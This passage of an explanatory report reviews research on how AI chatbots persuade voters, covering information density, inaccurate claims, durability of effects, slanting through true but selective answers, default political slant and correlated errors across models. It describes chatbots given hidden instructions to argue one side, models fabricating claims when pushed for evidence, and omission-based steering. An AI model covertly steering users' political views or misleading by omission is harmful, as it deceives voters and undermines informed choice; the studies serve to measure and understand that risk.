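| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a reason to try hard.

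The researchers coached the debaters with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

### Whether information does the persuading

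The coached debaters could not match the AI's speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore tested an AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed. Its lead over the debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

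Slowing the AI down also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell only about half as much. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. People who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

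The earlier UK experiments had similar results. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared their eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence and fewer than 10 otherwise. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among the developers' own models.

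But an extra claim can't always add 0.3 points. The slower AI made 25 fewer claims, which at that rate would have made it 7.5 points less persuasive, but it was only 4.2 points less persuasive. Extra claims probably add less when a conversation already contains many.

It is also unclear why claims persuade. Each claim might add a little to the overall effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Their speed limit made the AI's messages less informative, but it also made the AI slower and its messages shorter. However, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words.

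Chen and colleagues found evidence against the information account. They gave their chatbots the evidence-based instructions that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments, and on average these did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. The result varied by model. In the second experiment, the share of people persuaded rose with the evidence-based instructions from 17.4% to 20.3% for Claude and from 10.4% to 13.7% for Grok, but fell from 15.9% to 13.6% for Gemini and from 20.4% to 11.0% for GPT-5.

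The researchers then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link to attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the person to contact a state representative, had the strongest link. Attitudes shifted less in conversations where the chatbot challenged or rebutted the person. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A chatbot may suggest contacting a representative because the person has already been persuaded, and may argue more with someone who keeps resisting.

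Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results conflict with earlier work. They tested different models from the earlier studies, and some of the earlier evidence came from forbidding a chatbot to use facts, which may make it worse at conversation generally. Lin and colleagues had used this method in Canada and Poland. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot avoided facts. For Carney and the Polish candidates, avoiding facts made no clear difference to vote choice.

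Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5, while the UK researchers counted claims. A chatbot can make many claims without citing a source. The benchmark therefore shows that telling a model to use evidence can backfire, but it doesn't rule out that the number of claims matters. The speed-limit experiment is the best evidence that it does, because the researchers imposed the limit at random and the AI's advantage disappeared under it.

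Dense information may change political action less than it changes attitudes. As evidence, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which chatbots asked UK adults to sign real petitions and donate money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also ran their own fundraising experiment, in which they told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

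### Why less accurate chatbots persuaded more

Chatbots that made more claims also tended to make a larger share of false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the chatbot conversations in their study and had a version of GPT-4o with web search check them. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate with the evidence instructions and 70% without them. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

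These figures don't establish that falsehoods persuade better than facts, because a chatbot with a lower accuracy rate may still make more true claims. Suppose one chatbot makes 25 claims, of which 62% are accurate, and another makes 10, of which 78% are accurate. The first makes about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, and the second about 8 and 2. The first chatbot's greater effect could come entirely from its additional true claims.

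The researchers tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary evidence instructions, and its estimated effect was slightly smaller. This is a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the versions they tested is more convincing. Those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both the UK experiments and the election study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The most likely explanation is that a chatbot made to produce more evidence runs out of solid facts and adds doubtful ones.

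In the election study, chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia. Their estimated effect on vote choice was larger than the other chatbots' in Canada but smaller in the United States and Poland, which suggests that falsehoods are not especially persuasive. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread more errors on one side than the other, even when models are instructed to be truthful.

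In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied. Participants felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on whoever builds and deploys the chatbot than on its audiences.

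A rule that chatbots must be accurate would prevent false beliefs, but it might not prevent much persuasion. In trials by Costello and colleagues, such a rule made chatbots much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, because there was little true evidence for those theories. But there is plenty of true evidence both for and against a policy such as a rent cap.

### How long the change lasts

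About a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the first UK experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

The contest with human experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is consistent with no effect. At that rate, a conversation in the winter would have little effect on a vote the following November, while one in the last week of the campaign would have much more.

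The follow-ups also help rule out that participants simply gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since people would be unlikely to keep that up for months. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion in more ordinary use had little effect on political views.

### Why the UK knowledge trials found no effect

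These results seem to contradict the trials in which Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive and found no difference from the default version. Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield worked on the knowledge trials, the 76,977-person experiments and the contest with human experts, so rival research groups can't explain the conflict. The trials differ mainly in design, as this comparison with the 76,977-person experiments shows.

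| | Knowledge trial | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's task | Research two topics | Discuss one position |
| Chatbot's instruction | Support a randomly chosen view | Argue for a specified position |
| Outcome | Belief in true statements over false ones | Support for that position |
| Comparison group | People using the default chatbot | People with no persuasive conversation |

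The comparison group matters because an ordinary chatbot may also change people's minds. In the first UK knowledge trial, people who researched a topic with an ordinary chatbot or a search engine moved towards progressive opinions. Comparing a persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one therefore measures only the added effect of the instruction to persuade. The persuasion experiments measure the whole effect of the conversation, including any effect that a neutral discussion of the same facts would have had.

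The instruction probably hid some of the remaining effect, because the chatbot argued for randomly chosen views and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The same could happen in the ratings of political opinions, which compared progressive statements with conservative ones. The persuasion experiments avoided this by measuring how far each person moved towards their chatbot's position. They were also far larger than the knowledge trial, in which only 355 people used the persuasive version. Luettgau and colleagues could look for the hidden effect by sorting those people by the side their chatbot took.

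A persuasive conversation can make people better informed and more supportive of a policy at the same time, so an analysis of its effects might show no loss of knowledge. Suppose a chatbot instructed to support a rent cap gives a voter ten true facts about its benefits and none about its costs. The voter's support rises from 40 to 50, and they also do better on a quiz about rent caps. Researchers who gave only the quiz would conclude that the chatbot had informed the voter and would miss the 10-point shift in support.

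## How true answers can still mislead

If a chatbot accurately described the benefits of a rent cap but left out its drawbacks, a fact-checker would find no errors in the answer. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) quotes the persuasion researcher David Rand as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Four ways to slant a true answer

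Suppose the evidence shows that a rent cap saves current tenants money and reduces new building. A chatbot can favour the cap in four ways without writing a false sentence:

- Omission: it reports the savings and leaves out the fall in building.
- Emphasis: it reports both, but spends three paragraphs on the savings and half a sentence on the building.
- Targeting: it picks the facts that matter most to this voter. Someone who has mentioned a fear of eviction hears that caps help people stay in their homes, while someone with grown-up children hears what the children would save.
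- Wording: it writes that nine in ten tenants stay put, when it could have written that one in ten has to move.

Peters and colleagues class incomplete answers with inaccurate ones because both distort the evidence. They treat selective emphasis and slanted wording separately, as "expressive steering", in which the delivery biases the reader's judgement. Targeting is probably the hardest of the four to catch, because an auditor who sends every chatbot the same questions doesn't see how a chatbot would answer a voter who has just explained their worries.

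### What a trusting reader infers from a partial list

Suppose ten equally important facts bear on the rent cap. Four favour it and six count against it, so 40% of the evidence supports it. A chatbot reports all four favourable facts but only one of the unfavourable ones. Four of the five reported facts favour the cap, so a reader who trusts the chatbot infers that 80% of the evidence supports it.

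The reader's mistake is to treat the five facts as if the chatbot had drawn them at random. If it had, four favourable facts out of five would be a reasonable guide to the whole. The single unfavourable fact makes this mistake easier because it makes the answer look balanced.

Suppose ten facts bear on a rent cap, and a chatbot gives a voter only five of them, all accurate. An auditor who checked the five statements one by one would give the answer a perfect score. To see what was left out, the auditor would need the list of ten. Official sources supply something like that list for voting rules, which is how de la Fuente and colleagues could mark a correct answer as incomplete. Nobody publishes an agreed list of the facts that bear on a rent cap, or of how much each should count.

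### When readers can see through silence

Leaving things out sometimes fails to mislead people. The economist Paul Milgrom showed why in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose an official assessment scores the rent cap from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and only the campaign for the cap has seen the result. The campaign can publish the score or keep quiet, but can't change the score.

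If voters assumed that an unpublished score was average, a 5, then a campaign with a 6 or more would publish. Voters would work this out and conclude that an unpublished score was between 0 and 5, or 2.5 on average. A campaign with a 3, 4 or 5 would then do better to publish too. That would leave only scores of 0, 1 and 2 unpublished, so a campaign with a 2 would publish, and then so would a campaign with a 1. In the end, only a campaign with a 0 would have any reason not to publish, and voters would assume that an unpublished score was a 0.

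The same reasoning keeps the partial list from misleading a reader who knows that there are ten facts and that the chatbot is promoting a yes vote. The reader can infer that the chatbot would have reported every favourable fact it had, so the five missing facts must all count against the cap. That makes four facts for the cap and six against, which is correct.

Readers can see through a selective answer only if they know what the source wants, know that it has the missing information, and can rely on what it does disclose. Chatbot users usually lack the first two. They can't see the developer's system prompt, and even the developer may not know about a slant that came from training. People who ask a chatbot about rent caps often do so because they don't know the relevant facts, so they also can't tell how many there are.

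A chatbot may also leave out information for many innocent reasons, so a user who took every omission as a sign of slant would often be wrong. The chatbot may be keeping the answer short, it may not have searched, or its search may have missed something. States United found that ChatGPT left declared candidates out of most of its answers about governor's races, but nothing in those results suggests a motive.

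A little suspicion doesn't help much either. Suppose that after reading the list, someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the chatbot is slanted. If they give 90% of the weight to the trusting estimate of 80% and 10% to the suspicious estimate of 40%, they end up at 76%. A more lopsided list should make them more suspicious, but an honest chatbot would also give a lopsided list if the policy were good. Knowing more clearly which way the chatbot leans does seem to matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade less when people see them as politically biased.

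### Steering a voter who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, shows that a sender who can decide in advance what kind of information to produce can sometimes influence even a voter who knows the sender's aim and reasons perfectly. Milgrom's result therefore does not mean that such a voter is always safe.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy is good, and will vote yes if that chance reaches 50%. With no further information, the voter votes no. The sender wants a yes whether or not the policy is good, and adopts a rule of reporting "favourable" whenever the policy is good and in three out of seven cases when it is bad. The table shows what happens across 100 such policies.

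| | "Favourable" | "Unfavourable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policies | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Bad policies | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The voter knows the rule. When they see "favourable", they work out that 30 of the 60 policies with that report are good, a chance of exactly 50%, and vote yes. The sender therefore wins 60% of the time, compared with 30% under a fully honest rule. If the sender reported "favourable" every time, they would never win, because the report would carry no information and the voter would still think a policy had a 30% chance of being good.

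The sender can give favourable reports to at most three sevenths of the bad policies and still persuade the voter. If the sender gave them to half, 35 bad policies would join the 30 good ones, the chance of a good policy after a favourable report would fall to 46%, and the voter would always vote no. In general, the largest share of yes votes the sender can get is the voter's starting belief divided by the belief needed for a yes, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A more cautious voter who needed to be 75% sure would vote yes only 40% of the time.

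A favourable report leaves the voter believing there is a 50% chance that the policy is good, and an unfavourable one lowers that to zero. Both beliefs are right, and their average over all the reports is still 30%. Yet the voter makes as many mistakes as they would have made without any report. They would then have voted no every time and been wrong about the 30 good policies, whereas now they vote yes on 30 bad ones. Honest reports would have removed every mistake, so the sender has deprived the voter of all the benefit that the information could have brought.

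The sender can do all this without a false statement, by choosing a question whose true answer is yes for every good policy and for three sevenths of the bad ones. "Would current tenants pay less?" might be such a question. A chatbot that answers it truthfully, and never raises the question about new building, follows the sender's rule exactly.

This strategy works only if the sender commits to the rule before learning whether the policy is good, and the voter knows the rule and believes the sender will keep to it. Otherwise, a sender who learns that the policy is bad will be tempted to report "favourable" anyway, and the voter will expect this and ignore the report.

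A developer is well placed to meet half of this condition, because a system prompt applies the same instructions to millions of conversations. A canvasser would find it much harder to be so consistent. The other half is difficult, because even a developer that published its prompt would have to convince voters that it hadn't changed the prompt since.

A developer that hides its aim doesn't need to commit to anything. If voters wrongly believe the reports are honest, a chatbot that always reports "favourable" will persuade them every time until they find out. The 60% is what a sender can get from a voter who knows everything about the scheme except whether the policy is good, so real voters may be much easier to steer.

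*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses this theory to measure how well language models persuade. It treats persuasion as a sender's ability to move a receiver's beliefs in the sender's favour by choosing what information to reveal. More capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, achieved substantially larger gains.

### Facts chosen for one voter

The theory treats "good" and "bad" as the same for everyone, but voters care about different things. For example, someone may oppose a rent cap because they believe landlords would stop making repairs. Evidence about new construction might change their beliefs about construction without changing their opposition to the cap.

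Liu, Velez and Clifford tested this idea in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025). They used a language model to draw out an attitude that each participant held strongly and the "focal" belief that the participant described as central to it. Each participant then received, at random, a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against a "distal" belief that was relevant but that the participant hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text.

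Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. But arguments against the focal belief changed attitudes more, and for longer. The researchers suggest this may explain why fact-checks reliably correct beliefs but hardly ever shift attitudes. Many fact-checks may offer true and relevant corrections to beliefs that nobody's opinion rests on.

This seems to conflict with the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring added only 0.4 points on average, even when the chatbot had the participant's own reasons from the start. One possible explanation is that people bring up their main reason in conversation anyway, so an untailored chatbot soon has that information. Liu, Velez and Clifford also compared an argument that addressed the participant's focal belief with one that didn't, whereas an untailored chatbot that makes dozens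 of claims in nine minutes is likely to address that belief at some point. If these explanations are right, targeting would matter most in short answers, which have room for only two or three facts.

### Whether default chatbots slant their answers

Chatbots can favor one side even without a hidden instruction to do so. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics, when the two were still the expected nominees. The researchers asked each model for a neutral description of each policy, its benefits and its drawbacks, ten times each, and collected 48,600 answers.

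| | Biden's policies | Trump's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to describe benefits | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Refused to describe drawbacks | 35.6% | 16.9% |
| Average length on benefits | 170 words | 147 words |
| Average length on drawbacks | 144 words | 165 words |
| Tone of neutral descriptions (higher is more positive) | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The refusals are a form of omission, the differences in length are a form of emphasis, and the differences in tone are a matter of wording. The gap in refusals about drawbacks is the most striking. A voter who asked about the weaknesses of both candidates' policies would have been about twice as likely to get no answer about Biden's as about his opponent's. The tone scores are weaker evidence because they come from a tool that looks words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. A description of deportations will contain more negative words than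 one of health subsidies, whoever writes it.

The slant seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Potter and colleagues compared three models before and after this training and found that the gap in tone between the two candidates was wider afterwards. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with survey questions about policy. Most of the raw models answered near the political centre, while the finished chatbots answered much like strong Democrats. The developer controls this training but may not have intended the result.

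Slant in answers to survey questions may not carry over to ordinary use. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three AI judges rated 64% to 80% of the models' answers neutral. The rest leaned liberal more often than conservative, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

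### Whether a default slant moves voters

Potter and colleagues also ran an experiment with 935 registered US voters. Each voter first divided 100 points between Biden and Trump to show their leaning. Then 695 of them had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts about the candidates' policies. The researchers told the chatbots to discuss those policies but did not ask them to persuade anyone.

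After the conversations, the average lean towards Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the people who only wrote, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden's lead in vote choice grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and about a quarter of the undecided participants moved to Biden.

Llama gave the most pro-Biden answers of the three models. It moved undecided voters the most, from 50 to 57 points, but moved Trump's supporters the least. Some Trump supporters in the experiment complained that the chatbots were clearly left-wing, and came away supporting Trump more strongly. A milder slant may be more persuasive to people on the other side because they don't notice it. But the groups were small, and the link between the slant of the answers and how far Trump's supporters moved was too weak to distinguish from chance.

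The experiment can't show that slant caused the shift, because it had no balanced chatbot for comparison. A fair discussion of the two candidates' policies might also have helped Biden. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which aspect of the conversations moved people.

Aldahoul and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities. They first put survey questions to 43 models to find the most liberal and the most conservative ones on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each topic. For each proposal, software assigned the participant at random to one of six conditions:

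- a liberal or a conservative model with no instruction except to stay on the topic and behave naturally (two conditions)
- a liberal or a conservative model with a hidden instruction to argue its side (two conditions)
- a model told to present both sides
- no conversation

The conversations lasted three minutes, and afterwards participants said whether they supported the proposal. Without the hidden instruction, the models had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. Peters and colleagues cite both this paper and the one by Potter and colleagues as evidence that purely informational chats shift opinions, but this paper's revised version no longer supports that.

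The two results may be closer than they look. The interval in the newer study doesn't rule out a shift of about a percentage point, and Potter and colleagues found a shift of only about two points on their own scale. The model's slant may also not have appeared in the newer conversations. Only half of the uninstructed ones ended on the side the model had taken in the survey, as expected by chance. A model that answers a survey like a strong Democrat can still discuss gun control evenly, which leaves little slant for the user to absorb. The study is therefore better evidence about how mild the default slant was in these conversations than about whether a slanted answer would change users' views.

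### What a hidden instruction adds

When Aldahoul and colleagues told the same models to argue a side, the effect was 10.6 percentage points larger than without the instruction. Participants saw what looked like an informational chat and could not know about the instruction. Both conservative and liberal models moved people towards the position they argued for. People moved less when the chatbot argued against their own party, but the researchers had predicted no difference and want the result repeated before relying on it.

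Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had already seen something similar with a much older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the chatbot without mentioning bias. In one task, participants used it to learn about little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900, a US wildlife law. In about 81% of their opening questions, they just asked what the subject was, which is close to how voters use chatbots.

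Those who got a slanted version generally moved towards its side, including people from the opposite party. The exceptions were subjects that liberals tend to support, where the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. The researchers had checked the neutral version for balance with a political questionnaire, but it still shifted opinion when people asked it to explain something unfamiliar.

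In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drew up a budget, asked the chatbot for feedback and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so part of the effect came from advice they had requested.

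These experiments show that a hidden instruction to slant a chatbot's answers can sway people who think they are only getting information. But the experiments did not restrict the chatbots to true statements, and GPT-3.5 in particular made many errors, so some of the influence may have come from false claims. It is not yet known how much of the effect would remain if every statement were true, though the earlier finding that information density mattered more than falsehood suggests that a good deal would.

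### When a change of mind is learning

Someone could object that a voter who changes their mind after hearing true facts has simply learned something. The chatbot gave reasons the voter found convincing, and people rarely complain when a good teacher or a newspaper does the same. Every answer also leaves something out, so if omission were enough to make an answer manipulative, every answer would be manipulative.

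In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A selective answer doesn't fit neatly into either category, because voters can inspect the reasons it gives but not the ones it omits, and may believe there are no others. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, call telling beneficial from harmful influence a central challenge, because any standard has to be one that people with different politics could accept as legitimate.

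The results from Aldahoul and colleagues don't fit this objection, although true facts can teach. Their instructed chatbots moved people in opposite directions on the same proposals. The full evidence on a gun law can't favour both sides, so at least one group must have moved away from the position that a complete account would have supported. The chatbot that presented both sides left people, on average, where those who had no conversation were. Opinion moved because the other chatbots argued for one side, which the experimenters had chosen at random.

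People could still have learned something even if the average change was zero, if the balanced chatbot moved some of them up and others down. A lawyer's speech would also pull a jury in one direction or the other depending on who hired the lawyer, but the jury knows who that is and hears from the other side next.

That suggests we can separate learning from manipulation directly, by supplying the missing facts and seeing how support changes. Suppose three groups start with average support for the rent cap of 50 out of 100. One group gets the chatbot's partial list of five facts, and its support rises to 60. When its members then hear the other five facts, their support falls to 49. A second group hears all ten facts at once, in random order, and ends at 46. A third hears nothing and stays at 50.

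Support was 14 points higher among people who read the partial list than among people who had all the facts. Eleven of those points disappeared once the first group heard the rest, so that part of their support depended on not knowing it. The other 3 points remained, and first impressions may explain them. Learning can't, because both groups now had the same facts. If the first group had stayed at 60 and the second had also risen to 60, the change would look like learning, and the omission would have done no harm.

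Researchers need the second group. Without it, they would see support rise to 60 and fall to 49, and might conclude that the voter had ended up roughly where they should be. Waiting for the effect to fade can't replace the second group, because people forget sound lessons as well as misleading ones.

Nobody in the trials described so far gave people a selective set of true facts and then told them the rest. Costello and colleagues came closest. They found that a later correction reversed the effect of a chatbot that had promoted conspiracy theories, but their chatbots were free to lie, so the correction mostly had to replace falsehoods.

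Researchers could also show people the instruction and ask whether they still stand by their new opinion. This would test more directly for manipulation, defined as influence that people would not accept as fair if they saw how it worked. Fisher and colleagues told participants at the end that the chatbot might have been biased and offered to remove them from the study, but nobody accepted. That is weak evidence that they found the influence acceptable, because people might let researchers use their answers even if they were unhappy with how they had reached them.

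Both tests can give different results for different voters. A tenant who cares only about next year's rent may support the cap as strongly after hearing all ten facts as after hearing only five, so the omission did that tenant no harm. The same five facts could seriously mislead a neighbour who hopes someone will build more flats.

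## When agreement among developers protects voters

A voter who wonders what a chatbot has left out can ask a rival company's chatbot the same question. If the answers match, the voter will probably trust them more, which is reasonable when the chatbots tend to make different mistakes. But rival chatbots often share errors and may omit the same facts, in which case a second answer adds little.

### The hopeful argument

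Developers have different owners, politics and commercial interests, but if their chatbots all give accurate answers, supporters and opponents of a rent cap, for example, start from the same facts and can argue about their priorities. A developer whose chatbot gives voters false information stands out, because every rival's chatbot contradicts it. Few voters need to compare chatbots themselves, since one journalist who does can warn the others.

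The philosopher Dan Williams argued in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that social media took influence away from experts and that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

Matthews gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers, although only Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company.

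The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes how xAI tried to break from other developers in 2025 by telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to withdraw many of the changes. One analysis still placed Grok 4 slightly to the left of Claude.

That episode shows only that a clumsy change is easy to notice. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, a hidden instruction shifted participants' opinions without their knowledge.

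There is also little direct evidence that chatbots bring voters' opinions together. John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate the effect in a Financial Times column quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). According to a reply by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), the column used AI models to play the users and gave the chatbot's view a weight of 20% in each user's final opinion. Under that assumption, moderate chatbots are bound to make the simulated users more moderate. Rosen-Birch adds that the research the column cited in support tested chatbots instructed to persuade, and that the column ignored chatbots' tendency to agree with their users.

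The same chatbot may give different voters different facts. Cen and colleagues found that when users mentioned a party or an ethnic group, the answers changed more for some groups than for others. For some groups, the answers stayed close to those shown to users who gave no details.

Even if chatbots gave everyone the same picture, it could be a poor one. Matthews compares them with American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. Viewers shared a narrow view of the world. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for speaking in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation. Williams acknowledges a similar risk, according to the news site Hvylya, because expert opinion is often wrong and chatbots might reduce the variety of views in society.

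### When a second answer counts as evidence

Suppose two chatbots each answer correctly 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where yes and no are equally likely to be right. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong, both are right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree, such as when both answer yes, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

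If both chatbots copy the same web page, they always agree, so the second chatbot tells the voter nothing new. Their shared answer is right 80% of the time.

Most real pairs fall in between. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), when both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the share of answers both get wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.46, that is 0.04 + 0.46 × 0.16, or about 11%.

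| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Correlation of 0.46 | 71% | 11% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Chatbots agree more often when their errors are more similar, so frequent agreement can be a sign that their agreement is weaker evidence. When these two chatbots disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the voter can't tell which, and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. If a third, independent chatbot breaks the tie, the majority answer has an 80% chance of being right, the same as the answer from a single chatbot.

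### How often rival models share errors

Models often make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, two chatbots would rarely give the same wrong date for a deadline, because a deadline question has many possible wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

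Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, voters should therefore see fewer mistakes, but checking a second chatbot may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for each model's preferences among the options in a test of 46 difficult science questions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic still appeared to share some errors, which they made with high confidence, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

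More recent models also tend to get the same questions wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine developers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of exam questions and 0.38 on a harder set. The correlation was only slightly lower for models from different developers than for models from the same developer (0.46 versus 0.53 on the mixture, and 0.38 versus 0.40 on the harder set).

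In a larger test, all 67 models from 21 developers missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Asking all 67 models would not have produced a correct answer to any of those problems. When Josef Chen asked models a set of hard science questions without answer options, which is how voters ask, all the models missed the same 12.7%.

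A second chatbot's accuracy can matter more than its independence from the first. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge factual claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet both models in a mixed-family pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, almost as often as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With a different method of reading the verdicts, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

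A voter gains more from a second chatbot that is more accurate than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first's. By the formula, two models with error rates of 20% and an error correlation of 0.36 are both wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving the second model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%.

Taking a vote among chatbots can even give voters a less accurate answer than the best single chatbot would. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on national law, which, like election rules, is local and easy to confuse with the law elsewhere. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions,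 but someone who didn't know the law could not have told which one to believe.

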